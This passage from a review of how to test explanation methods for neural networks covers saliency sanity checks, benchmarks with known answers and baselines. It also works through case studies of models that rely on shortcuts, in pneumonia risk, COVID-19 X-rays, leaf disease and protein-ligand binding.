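Integrated Gradients, which measures each pixel's contribution relative to a reference image, gave a mixed result. The outline of the bird stayed visible in its maps after a lot of scrambling, but the signs of the scores (whether a pixel counted for or against the answer) soon had no relation to the original ones. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who had helped to invent the method, defended it in *A Note about*, a reply to an earlier version of the study. They noted that nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical picture of a handwritten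 digit are black. With a black reference image, Integrated Gradients gives those pixels a score of zero whatever the network, so any two maps match there. When they left the black pixels out, the correlation fell to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was random, and when they kept the signs it fell to 0. They did not claim that this made the maps trustworthy, but it does mean that a map showing only the strength of the scores can hide the difference between a trained network and a random one.

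Some methods may fail the test because of the images chosen. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a correct map for a trained network and a map for a random one may both highlight it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore built tasks where the two maps should differ. In one task, each picture showed an object from each of two groups, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the object from the first group determined the label. Guided BackProp's maps highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one, so the method passed on this task. They concluded that the test, done carefully, may be too easy to pass to help much in choosing between methods.

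*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reports two more problems with the randomisation test. A method that outputs random noise gets an excellent score, because two noise maps don't resemble each other. The test also scrambles the network from the top down, so the lower layers stay intact for most of it. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the scrambled network won't either, and a faithful map should stay blank there, which lowers its score. When Binder, Weber and colleagues instead blurred the highlighted parts of an image and measured the effect on the output, Guided BackProp did better than the plain gradient, the reverse of their order in the randomisation test.

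The result can also depend on which layers are scrambled. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) reports twelve correlations from running the test on one pair of images in three ways. Eleven lie between −0.18 and 0.30, but scrambling the fourth layer alone left the map almost the same, with a correlation of 0.92. Either that layer mattered little to the output or the method missed its effect, and the correlation doesn't show which.

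An explanation method is not worth using if its signed maps stay much the same after the model's weights are fully randomised, on a task where the maps ought to change. Passing this test is much weaker evidence that a method works, because random noise also passes.

### Benchmarks with a known answer

If scientists knew the right map, they could score a method directly. McCloskey and colleagues arranged this for molecules by inventing the binding rules themselves. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2022), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, did it for climate. They generated a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature, each with 458 grid points and with the same correlations between places as real observations. They then calculated a target for each map as a sum of separate functions, one for each point:

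$$F(x)=C_1(x_1)+C_2(x_2)+\dots+C_{458}(x_{458})$$

Each $C_i$ is a line with several bends, so the target is not a simple weighted sum. $C_i$ is zero when the temperature at point $i$ is average. Because the points do not interact, the true contribution of point $i$ is $C_i(x_i)$. A neural network trained on 900,000 of the maps explained 99% of the variation in the target on the remaining 100,000, while a linear model explained 65%.

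Four methods produced maps whose correlation with the true contributions averaged about 0.8. They were Integrated Gradients, input times gradient, occlusion (setting one input to zero and measuring how much the output changes) and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the prediction back through the network and divides it among the inputs. Another common version of LRP mixed up positive and negative contributions.

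The plain gradient, which passes the randomisation test, scored about zero because it measures how sensitive the prediction is to each input, not how much each input contributed to it. Suppose the prediction rises by 3 for every degree that a patch of sea warms, and the patch is now 2 degrees colder than average. The gradient is +3, but the patch has contributed −6 to the prediction. A scientist needs the gradient to work out what would happen if the patch warmed, and the contribution to explain why this prediction came out low.

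The missing 0.2 must come from the network, because occlusion gives exactly $C_i(x_i)$ for a sum of separate functions, and its map would be perfect if the network computed the function perfectly. The network predicted almost everything correctly but weighed the places somewhat differently from the true function. Models of equal accuracy can work in different ways, which matters when a scientist wants to learn about nature from one. A benchmark of this kind therefore tests the method and the network together. It is also an easy test, because its inputs do not interact. In the storm example, warm sea and low shear together added 10 knots beyond their separate effects, and a benchmark built from separate functions cannot show how well a method handles such a case.

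Researchers can build similar benchmarks in other fields. *BaGGLS* (2025) describes one for genomics that uses artificial DNA sequences containing real motifs, the short patterns that proteins bind to.

### The choice of baseline

The true contributions in the climate benchmark assume that the comparison is with average temperatures. Every contribution needs a comparison of this kind, called a baseline. For a model that is a plain weighted sum, the contribution of input $i$ is $w_i(x_i-x'_i)$, where $w_i$ is its weight and $x'_i$ its baseline value. Integrated Gradients extends this to curved models by replacing the fixed weight with the average gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the actual input:

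$$R_i=(x_i-x'_i)\times\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|_{x'+\frac{j}{m}(x-x')}$$

Here $f$ is the model and $m$ is the number of steps along the path. The scores add up to the model's output for the actual input minus its output for the baseline.

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, showed how much the choice of baseline matters. They trained a network to estimate the planet's underlying average temperature, without natural year-to-year variation, from a map of one simulated year. The network estimated 15.4°C for 2022, and they explained this estimate relative to four baselines.

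| Baseline | Network's output for the baseline | Scores add up to | Where the largest scores fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°C everywhere | about 0°C | +15.4°C | Tropics and subtropics, part of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, north Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | North Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, north Pacific |

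All four maps can be faithful, since they explain different things. The first shows why the network estimated that the Earth's temperature was well above freezing, and the second shows why it estimated a higher temperature for 2022 than for the nineteenth century. Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP gave almost identical maps when they used the same baseline.

The second map also shows how a faithful explanation can mislead someone who reads it as a finding about the climate. The far north warmed strongly between 1850–1880 and 2022 in the simulation, but its scores are close to zero, so a reader who took the scores for amounts of warming would wrongly conclude that the Arctic had barely warmed. Mamalakis and colleagues suggest that the network doesn't rely on temperatures there because they vary so much from year to year.

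Some software uses a fixed baseline without notifying the user. Input times gradient and standard LRP both use zero, and many climate datasets are rescaled so that zero means average. In such data, these methods always give a region at its average temperature a score of zero, even if that average temperature was the reason for the prediction.

### Ranking methods for a particular job

Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the right XAI method* (XAI is short for explainable AI), took a network that guesses the decade from a simulated map of global temperatures and compared ways of explaining it. For the year 2068, two of the methods gave opposite signs to parts of the same map. With no known answer to check against, they scored each method on five properties:

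- robustness, or how little the map changes when the input changes slightly
- faithfulness, or how much the prediction changes when one masks the points with the highest scores
- randomisation, which includes the scrambling test
- complexity, or whether a few points stand out clearly
- localisation, or how many of the top points fall in a region that experts expect to matter, here a patch of the North Atlantic that cools while the rest of the planet warms

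They put every result on one scale by comparing it with a map of random numbers. If $q$ is the method's score, $q_r$ the random map's and $q^*$ the best possible, then

$$\text{skill}=\frac{q-q_r}{q^*-q_r}$$

so 0 is no better than random and 1 is perfect. On the simpler of their two networks, every method had a robustness skill between 0.85 and 0.93, so that property hardly helped to choose. The others pulled in different directions. Integrated Gradients, input times gradient and one version of LRP were the most faithful, with skills of up to about 0.6, while the gradient and its variants did better on the scrambling test. Binder and colleagues' point about noise may explain part of the gradient's advantage there.

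Bommer and colleagues recommend that scientists decide which properties their problem needs, score several explanation methods on those properties, and choose based on the scores. For their problem, they picked LRP and suggested using a gradient method alongside it. The scores for robustness, complexity and localisation changed with the type of network, so a ranking from someone else's model may not apply to a scientist's own.

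Localisation needs care because it measures alignment with domain knowledge. A scientist who picks a method because its maps highlight the expected region can't then count an aligned map as evidence for the model. This is the same problem as picking the best of four maps, except that the selection happens one step earlier. All the methods scored low on localisation, which could mean that the researchers drew the region badly or that the network had not learned to use that region.

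### When methods disagree

Different explanation methods often give conflicting answers about the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanations at work. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method, and 21 had seen them conflict. They mostly compared which inputs ranked highest, in what order and with what sign, rather than the raw scores, which are on different scales.

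The researchers turned these habits into six measures. Suppose two methods explain the same storm forecast. Method A ranks sea temperature first, wind shear second and humidity third, with shear lowering the forecast and the other two raising it. Method B ranks sea temperature first, humidity second and shear third, with all three raising the forecast.

| Measure | What it counts | Storm example |
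|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top inputs that both methods list | 3 of 3 |
| Rank agreement | Share in the same position | 1 of 3 |
| Sign agreement | Share with the same sign | 2 of 3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 1 of 3 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the whole order | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs in the same order | 2 of 3 |

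The two methods agree completely or hardly at all, depending on the row. A paper that reports only the first measure could make the methods look consistent, even though their results conflict on whether shear strengthens the storm.

Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a network that sorted news stories by topic, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when they scored segments of the picture (a rank correlation of 0.90), but two gradient-based methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001. The methods disagreed at least as much about neural networks as about a simple linear model.

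They then showed 25 people, most of whom had used such methods, pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. People who chose SHAP or LIME often said only that these suit data in tables. A third of the reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third (32%) were that one explanation better matched the participant's intuition. Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving the disagreements, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. The sample was small and consisted of machine learning people. Domain scientists have stronger intuitions about their subject and might rely on them more.

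When two explanation methods conflict, that does not mean that either is wrong. One may measure sensitivity and the other contribution, or they may use different baselines, in which case the scientist only has to decide which measure or baseline is relevant. If both measure contributions from the same baseline, they may still divide joint effects differently, or one may be a poor approximation. Agreement doesn't prove much either, since related methods can share a mistake. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model itself so that explanation methods agree about it. That might produce a model that is easier to explain, but the agreement would no longer be independent evidence that the explanations are right.

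### A recent audit in genomics

Most of these tests are several years old, and biologists seem to use them rarely. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to extract information from 3,575 papers on interpretable machine learning in genomics, published between 2010 and 2025. A manual check of 100 papers agreed with the language model 98% of the time. In 86% of the papers, researchers used a single explanation method. Nearly half relied on visual inspection to validate the results, and 2.81% reported laboratory experiments. Most described one to three cases where the explanation matched known biology, without reporting how many other cases the researchers had examined.

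Zhou and colleagues then tested five methods on three recent DNA models. The task was to predict whether a transcription factor, a protein that controls genes, binds to a stretch of DNA. They chose five transcription factors, some with long, clear motifs and others with motifs that are easy to confuse with the general make-up of the surrounding DNA.

The methods disagreed. The highest average rank correlation between any two was 0.373, and one pair's was slightly negative. Rank correlation counts every position, including the many that hardly matter, so some of this disagreement is harmless. On the 20 most important positions, the best-matched pair had an overlap score of 0.494. The score divides the number of positions both methods chose by the number either chose, so the two methods shared about 13 of their 20 positions, although the paper describes the score as agreement on fewer than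 half. For most purposes that is moderate agreement, and the other pairs agreed less.

To test faithfulness, Zhou and colleagues masked the positions with the highest scores, a few at a time, and tracked the predicted chance of binding. For CTCF, a protein with a long motif, this fell quickly when the better methods chose the positions. For SP1 and TBP, it stayed near 1 through most of the masking, whichever method was used. They conclude that no method found what drove those predictions. The model may also respond strangely to sequences full of blanks, which it rarely or never saw in training. Binder and colleagues mention as a weakness of masking tests that the altered inputs become unlike real ones.

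Last, the researchers compared the maps with biology by checking whether the highest-scoring stretch overlapped the motif that laboratory data had located. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the typical overlap was above 0.5 for CTCF, 0.2 to 0.4 for two other proteins, and close to zero for SP1 and TBP. Single sequences with an excellent match were still easy to find, so three good examples in a paper are little evidence of how well the maps match overall. A low overlap doesn't show whether the map or the model is at fault, because the model may predict binding from the surrounding DNA instead of the motif.

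Each position in a DNA sequence holds one of four letters, with nothing in between, but a gradient measures the effect of a tiny step away from a letter. *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (2026) explains that this mismatch adds noise to gradient-based maps. It also describes a more direct approach, which is to change the sequence on the computer and see what the model then predicts.

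### What no method can guarantee

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem shows that, in the worst case, SHAP and Integrated Gradients may do no better than guessing at how a model behaves near a particular input. The theorem assumes that the input can vary a little around its current value and that some of the baseline lies outside that small range. It also assumes that the model comes from a family flexible enough to take any shape inside the range and a simple bent line outside it, which includes ordinary neural networks but not linear models.

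When an explanation's scores must add up to the difference from a baseline, they may not show how the model responds to a small change in an input. Suppose two models predict storm strength from sea temperature alone. The temperature is now 28°C and the baseline is 20°C. With only one input, its score must be the output at 28°C minus the output at 20°C. Model A gives 5 at 20°C and 15 at 28°C, and its output is still rising at 28°C. Model B gives the same two outputs but peaks at 27°C, so its output is falling at 28°C. Sea temperature gets a score of 10 in both models, so a forecaster can't use the score to work out whether slightly warmer water would strengthen the predicted storm.

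In experiments on eight standard datasets, Bilodeau and colleagues found that the gradient, the smoothed gradient and LIME sometimes did much better than SHAP on tabular data, because they depend only on the model's behaviour near the case being explained. On images, every method performed close to random guessing.

They also calculated how many runs it takes to check a suspect input by varying it, the approach they recommend. Suppose the model's output can change by at most $L$ for each unit of input, and the scientist wants to detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ within a range $\delta$. Running the model at $n$ random points in the range catches a model that responds to the input with probability

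$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

and never flags a model that ignores it. With $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, five runs give a 92% chance. The cost climbs steeply when several inputs may act together. For ten pixels of a watermark it takes about 20,000 runs to pass 90%, which is still practical for a fast model but not for a whole image.

Explanations can also be made misleading on purpose. Krishna and colleagues cite work by Slack and colleagues, who showed that a developer can manipulate LIME and SHAP so that a biased model gets an innocent-looking explanation. Both methods create unrealistic inputs to test the model, and a model can behave well on those but badly on real ones. Lakkaraju and Bastani studied whether misleading explanations could persuade domain experts to use a racially biased model. Few scientists have to worry about a hostile developer,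 but someone using a model from an outside supplier should not accept the supplier's explanations as proof of how it works. A model can also behave differently on real and unrealistic inputs by accident, because training does nothing to make it behave sensibly on unrealistic ones.

### Checks to run before reading a map

A scientist can do most of these checks in an afternoon on a moderately sized model. They should come before anyone looks at the maps for the cases of interest, because it is hard to judge the methods fairly after seeing which one gives the expected picture.

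1. Write down whether the map should show sensitivity or contribution and, if contribution, compared with what. Look up the software's default baseline and change it if it does not fit.
2. Scramble the model's weights, all of them as well as layer by layer, and recompute some maps. Keep the signs and leave out inputs that must score zero. If the maps barely change, drop the method, unless there is a good reason why a random network should give the same map.
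3. Replace the inputs with the highest scores by realistic values from other cases, and do the same to an equal number of inputs picked at random. A faithful map of contributions should usually produce a clearly larger change in the output than the random choice does.
4. Keep the real inputs but invent a target from a known rule, including at least one interaction. Train the same kind of model on it and see which methods recover the rule. If the model predicts the invented target poorly, the exercise says nothing about the methods.
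5. Run the chosen method on a random sample of cases and report all of them, including those where the map looks wrong.

If the concern is one specific input, such as a hospital tag or the laboratory that made a compound, testing it directly is quicker than using an explanation map. Researchers can change that input in a few hundred real cases, keep everything else the same, and count how often the prediction changes.

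## Explanations that reveal a model relying on the wrong signal

Someone has to suspect an input before they can test directly whether a model relies on it. In models of pneumonia, COVID-19 and plant disease, researchers used explanations to identify a suspect input after the models had done well on held-out data. These cases are the strongest argument for letting an explanation lower confidence.

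### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the rest at home. The most accurate models were neural networks. The project also tried a less accurate program that produced readable rules, and one of these rules assigned patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of death than other patients.

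Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but a rule linking asthma to a lower risk of death matched the data. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than the average pneumonia patient. A model that used this pattern to decide who could stay at home would deprive asthma patients of the care that had lowered their risk.

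The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern from the same data. They knew several ways to correct it, such as leaving asthma out of the inputs, but they rejected the networks because they could not find other patterns like it. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received extra care and so appeared to be at low risk. The project chose logistic regression, a weighted sum of the inputs in which anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it. On one dataset this meant accepting an AUC of 0.77 instead of 0.86, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

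Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate readable model on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. It adds up one curve for each input and a few terms for pairs of inputs:

$$g(E[y])=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i\neq j}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Here $E[y]$ is the predicted probability of death, $g$ converts it to a scale on which contributions can be added, and $\beta_0$ is a constant. A doctor can view each $f_j$ as a graph, for example of risk against age. The model had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the better of two less readable methods. Its asthma graph again showed a lower predicted risk, as did its graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. If doctors confirm this, they can delete or redraw those graphs.

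The graphs are the model, so their faithfulness was not in doubt. Knowing how hospitals treat asthma patients was enough to diagnose the problem without an experiment. More test data might not have revealed it. Asthma does not protect people from pneumonia, but the model's predictions for asthma patients are accurate wherever hospitals give them the same intensive care, so records from a second hospital with that practice would have supported the model. Its predictions would fail only when doctors used them to withhold that care.

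### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, many groups reported neural networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such models to see what they had learned. Their first dataset followed the usual approach of combining X-rays from different sources, with 112,120 images without COVID-19 from one US hospital and 408 images of COVID-19 patients from figures in scientific papers and other online sources. A model could therefore use any consistent difference between the two sources, even a trivial one, to tell which images showed COVID-19 patients. Their second dataset took both kinds of image from one region of Spain, which they expected to reduce this problem.

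DeGrave and colleagues trained models on each dataset and tested them on both. The average AUCs were 0.992 and 0.995 on held-out images from the same sources, but fell to 0.76 and 0.70 on images from the other dataset, so the models lost about half of their advantage over guessing. Simpler models had the same problem. The drop also remained when the researchers counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease, so infected patients with normal-looking lungs did not cause it.

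The saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted laterality markers (the letters on an X-ray that show left and right), arrows, and the edges of the image. In one image of a COVID-19 patient, the map highlighted only the diaphragm.

To confirm that the markers mattered, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a COVID-19-positive image and a negative one. The model's predicted chance of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about 50%. For the positive image it fell, but stayed above 98%. When they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size instead, at most four had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of an image, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 images, also raised the predicted chance.

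They then trained another kind of network to redraw negative X-rays so that they looked positive, and the reverse. This network made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as the presence or absence of real disease would, but it also added or removed markers and changed the borders. The original models usually switched their answers on the redrawn images. The models may therefore have used some real signs of disease along with the shortcuts, and a saliency map doesn't show how much of the accuracy came from each.

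*The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) found similar faults in three published models, whose performance dropped steeply on outside images. A clinical review of 500 saliency maps found that they often highlighted bones and soft tissue instead of the hazy patches that COVID-19 typically causes in both lungs. One of these maps came from a correct diagnosis that the model had given a probability of 94%, but the map was still a good reason to doubt that the model would perform well at another hospital.

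DeGrave and Janizek told Physics World that changing the data made far more difference than changing the type of network. They recommended that every hospital in a study supply images of patients with and without the disease, so that the source of an image does not reveal the diagnosis.

### Diseased leaves and the gel beneath them

In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) went further by using the explanation to repair the model. They trained networks to tell healthy sugar-beet leaves from those infected with a fungus. Each sample was a small disc cut from a leaf and placed on agar, a nutrient gel. One network used hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths than an ordinary photograph. Its accuracy on held-out samples, averaged over the two classes, was 99%, compared with 50% for guessing. This was suspiciously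 high, since about half of the infected samples had no visible spots.

The network's saliency maps highlighted the leaf in healthy samples but the agar in infected ones, even when the leaf had obvious spots. The researchers then measured the light reflected by the agar and found that it differed between healthy and infected samples. This difference was a real signal that the network could use, but it would be useless in a field.

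A plant physiologist examined the maps and decided that the background was always a wrong reason. The researchers turned this judgement into a mask $A$ for each image, equal to 1 on the background and 0 on the leaf, and retrained the network with a penalty. Leaving out a standard term that keeps the weights small, the quantity to minimise was

$$L=\text{prediction error}+\lambda\sum_{n,d}\bigl(A_{nd}\,g_{nd}\bigr)^2$$

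where $g_{nd}$ measures how sensitive the answer for image $n$ is to location $d$ in the network's last image layer, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The network could still use the leaf freely, but relying on the agar now counted as an error.

After the repair, the maps highlighted only the leaf, and often the spots themselves. This is weak evidence that the repair worked, because the penalty acts on the same gradients that produce the maps. A better test was to replace the agar in the test images with neutral values.

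| Hyperspectral network | Original images | Agar replaced by average background | Agar replaced by average of whole image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 99% | 81% | 50% |
| After correction | 95% | 87% | 82% |

The correction lowered the ordinary test score and raised the scores on images without the shortcut. Removing words like "Posting" had a similar effect for Ribeiro and colleagues. With ordinary colour photographs, however, no setting of the penalty made the network ignore the background completely.

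Another way to correct a model is to add copies of a training image in which the irrelevant part has been scrambled but the label stays the same. In an experiment on pictures of clothing with a shortcut planted in the corner, adding one copy per image raised test accuracy from 48% to 82%. The corrections came from a simulated user who never made mistakes, but a real expert would make some.

Schramowski and colleagues also studied trust, but with 106 online participants rather than biologists. They showed them a simulated AI learning to classify grids of nine black or white squares by a rule that the participants already knew. Its accuracy rose from 50% to 100% over 30 images. Some people saw only its answers, while others also saw which squares it supposedly used. When those squares matched the true rule, the explanations could raise trust early on, while the AI was still making many mistakes.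 When the explanations settled on a wrong rule, people withheld trust even after the answers had become perfect. Participants could recognise a wrong reason immediately because they had been told the right one. The study did not measure whether correcting a model through its explanations makes scientists trust it more.

### Predicting binding without the protein

Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, argue that standard evaluation cannot easily identify faults like these without explanations. But a simple extra control can be enough to reveal them, as in a case from drug discovery. Chen, Cruz and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden bias in the DUD-E dataset leads to misleading performance*, studied networks that use a three-dimensional grid of the atoms in a molecule and a protein to predict whether the two will bind. The data covered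 102 proteins, each with known binders and decoys, which are molecules chosen because they probably do not bind. The networks' average AUC was 0.98.

Binding depends on how the molecule and the protein fit together, so a network that has learned about binding should fail without the protein. Chen and colleagues trained a second set of networks with a single dummy atom in place of each protein, and the average AUC was again 0.98. This showed that the data could be classified without the protein, but the original networks might still have used it. Chen and colleagues therefore tested the original networks, which had been trained with the protein, after removing it from the test data. The AUC changed by 0.0006 on average.

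The way the dataset was built explains this. Known binders of a protein tend to resemble each other. To avoid including real binders among the decoys, the dataset's builders had discarded the 75% of candidate decoys that looked most like the binders, which made the remaining decoys easy to spot. A simple program that copies labels from the most similar known molecules scored above 0.90 for 97 of the 102 proteins.

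Chen and colleagues then replaced the decoys with molecules known to bind to other proteins. When they tested networks on proteins with a different function from the one used in training, the average AUC fell from 0.618 to 0.500, which is chance level. On the same protein, it fell only from 0.983 to 0.927. A chemist could therefore have some confidence in a prediction about a close relative of a known drug, but no confidence that the network had learned the physics of binding.

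A faithful saliency map covering both the protein and the molecule might have pointed to the problem here. A map of the molecule alone would probably have looked reasonable, since it would have highlighted features that known binders share. *Scoring Functions for Protein-Ligand Binding Affinity Prediction Using Structure-based Deep Learning* (2022), a review of such models, passes on the advice to test how well models perform given only the molecule and given only the protein.

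### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

A radiologist can tell immediately that a letter in the corner of an X-ray is not a sign of disease. Most published successes involve shortcuts that are this easy to recognize, and cases where no map exposed the shortcut would not have been published as successes. Adebayo and colleagues avoided this selection effect by planting the shortcuts themselves, as described earlier. They compared maps from four attribution methods on a scale of visual similarity, where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. The table gives the range across the four methods when the shortcut was a hospital tag.

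| Maps compared | Hand X-rays | Dog photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model with the tag present, against an ideal map that highlights only the tag | 0.65–0.81 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Normal model with the tag present, against the same ideal map | 0.46–0.61 | 0.73–0.81 |
| Shortcut model against normal model, with no tag present | 0.35–0.75 | 0.39–0.64 |

On dog photographs, the maps highlighted the tag almost as strongly when the model ignored it as when the model used it. With the plain gradient, maps from the model that ignored the tag were even closer to the ideal "tag only" map than maps from the model that used it (0.76 against 0.71). A highlighted tag in these photographs therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1. It gives a scientist a reason to test whether the model uses the tag, but it should not lower confidence much before that test is done.

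Background blur was harder to detect than an added tag. All the methods detected it poorly, even when the researchers knew what to look for. Unlike a tag, blur affects a whole region, and a coloured patch over the background doesn't show which feature of the background the model is using.

The method that scores reliance on named concepts detected the tag if the tag was on the user's list. If the list contained only medical concepts, a statistical test did not distinguish the shortcut model from the normal one. In the user study by Adebayo and colleagues, participants who knew about possible shortcuts gave the shortcut model a median rating of 2 out of 5 with this method, 3 with saliency maps and 4 with no explanation, so the warning alone was not enough to make people reject the model.

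These results are compatible with the finding in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations can carry information about unsuspected shortcuts. Without the tag, three of the four methods gave maps for the shortcut model whose similarity to the normal model's maps was weak or just above weak, so the maps did differ. But a scientist with only one model has no normal version to compare it with, and wouldn't know which differences were due to a tag.

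### Warnings about single predictions

A hospital might hope to use saliency maps more narrowly, to warn that a particular prediction is wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this on 25,554 X-rays. They trained two networks on images from one US hospital and tested them at that hospital, at Stanford, and at two hospitals in Hanoi. For each finding a network reported, they measured how strongly the map concentrated on the chest rather than the rest of the image, then calculated an AUC for how well this measure separated correct findings from false ones.

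For the better network, the measure scored 0.48 at the training hospital, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Hanoi. A much simpler signal, how far the network's output was above its threshold for reporting a finding, scored 0.65, 0.61 and 0.69. Adding the maps to a warning system based on the network's confidence never improved it by more than 0.011, and in Hanoi it made the system worse. After accounting for confidence, maps focused on the chest were associated with slightly more errors at the training hospital but fewer in Hanoi, so a rule learned at one site was wrong at the other.

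These maps had passed the scrambling test, so they did depend on what the networks had learned. However, the study judged maps by a crude score for the whole chest, which would miss errors a radiologist might notice, such as a map highlighting the wrong part of a lung. The study is therefore strong evidence against trusting a single diagnosis because "the model looked at the chest", but weaker evidence against careful reading by an expert. It also doesn't conflict with the COVID-19 case, where DeGrave and colleagues used maps to find a fault in the model as a whole and then confirmed it by editing images.

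### Explanations compared with other checks

Removing an input and testing at another site can each expose a shortcut without an explanation. They have different blind spots.

| Check | What the scientist must know first | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading explanations | What a wrong reason looks like | A visible shortcut that nobody had thought of | Blur and other diffuse signals; shortcuts absent from the cases examined |
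| Removing a suspected shortcut | Which signal to suspect | Reliance on that signal, wherever it is in the input | Every other shortcut |
| Removing the intended signal | What the model ought to use | A model that does well without it | A model that uses both the intended signal and a shortcut |
| Testing at another site | Nothing about the shortcut | Any shortcut that fails there | Shortcuts that also work there |

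Testing a model at another site can reveal failures unrelated to which signals it relies on. When Chapagai and colleagues tested their better network at Stanford, it was still fairly good at ranking patients with fluid in the lungs above those without, but it detected under 1% of the patients who had the condition, compared with 42% at the training hospital. The threshold for reporting the condition no longer suited the patients, which a saliency map would not show.

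Some shortcuts also work at new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam almost as well at new hospitals as at the original ones. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both places, a model that detects sex will keep some of its accuracy. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of the disease. The binding data had the same problem. Chen and colleagues trained networks on 10 proteins and tested them on the other 92, and the average AUC was 0.80 with or without the protein as input. Testing on new proteins did not expose the fault because the same rules had produced their decoys.

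A drop in performance at a new site also does not identify its cause. An explanation can suggest one, such as the marker or the agar, and the scientist can then change that feature and see whether the prediction changes. An unfamiliar highlighted feature needs the same test, because it may occasionally be a real discovery.

Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data before examining any model. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018) describes a network trained on X-rays from two hospital systems with very different rates of pneumonia. The network's AUC was 0.931 on the combined test set, but only 0.805 and 0.733 within the individual systems. Ranking patients only by the pneumonia rate at their hospital gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined set. That calculation requires only a list of hospitals and diagnoses, and it shows how well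 the hospital alone predicts pneumonia.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) automates this kind of check. It trains small "detective" models that each respond to only one property, such as sharpness or contrast, and tests whether they can separate patients with and without COVID-19. They could in a popular public dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had compiled. Sharpness and contrast affect the whole image, so a saliency map would probably miss these shortcuts. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) describes a free tool that screens large collections of X-rays and suggests images for a person to review. Both approaches depend on someone having listed the right properties to check.

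### Why a clean explanation is weak evidence

Suppose a scientist thinks there is a 30% chance that a model relies on a shortcut. Assume that explanation maps look suspicious for 40% of shortcut models and 20% of sound ones. If this model's maps look clean, the chance of a shortcut falls only to 24%. If they look suspicious, it rises to 46%, so neither result is decisive.

A suspicious map shows the scientist which feature to remove as a test. If that test gives the right answer 95% of the time, a positive result raises the chance of a shortcut from 46% to 94%. With a clean map, the scientist has no feature to remove, so confidence stays near where it started. More clean maps from the same hospital or laboratory add little, because a shortcut that the method can't display will be missing from all of them.

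When an explanation map shows no obvious shortcut, removing the signal that ought to matter is a more useful test than removing a suspected shortcut, because the scientist doesn't have to guess what the shortcut is. For example, a radiologist can black out the lungs in an image, and a plant scientist can cover the leaf. If the model still does well, it must be using something else. If it fails, it needs the intended signal, but it may also be using a shortcut.

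## How experts judge explanations by what they already know

A radiologist might object to a saliency map because it highlights a letter in the corner of an X-ray. The radiologist is then judging whether the map agrees with domain knowledge, not whether it faithfully shows what the model relied on. An experiment with doctors tested how much weight experts give to each criterion.

### Doctors, students and invented maps

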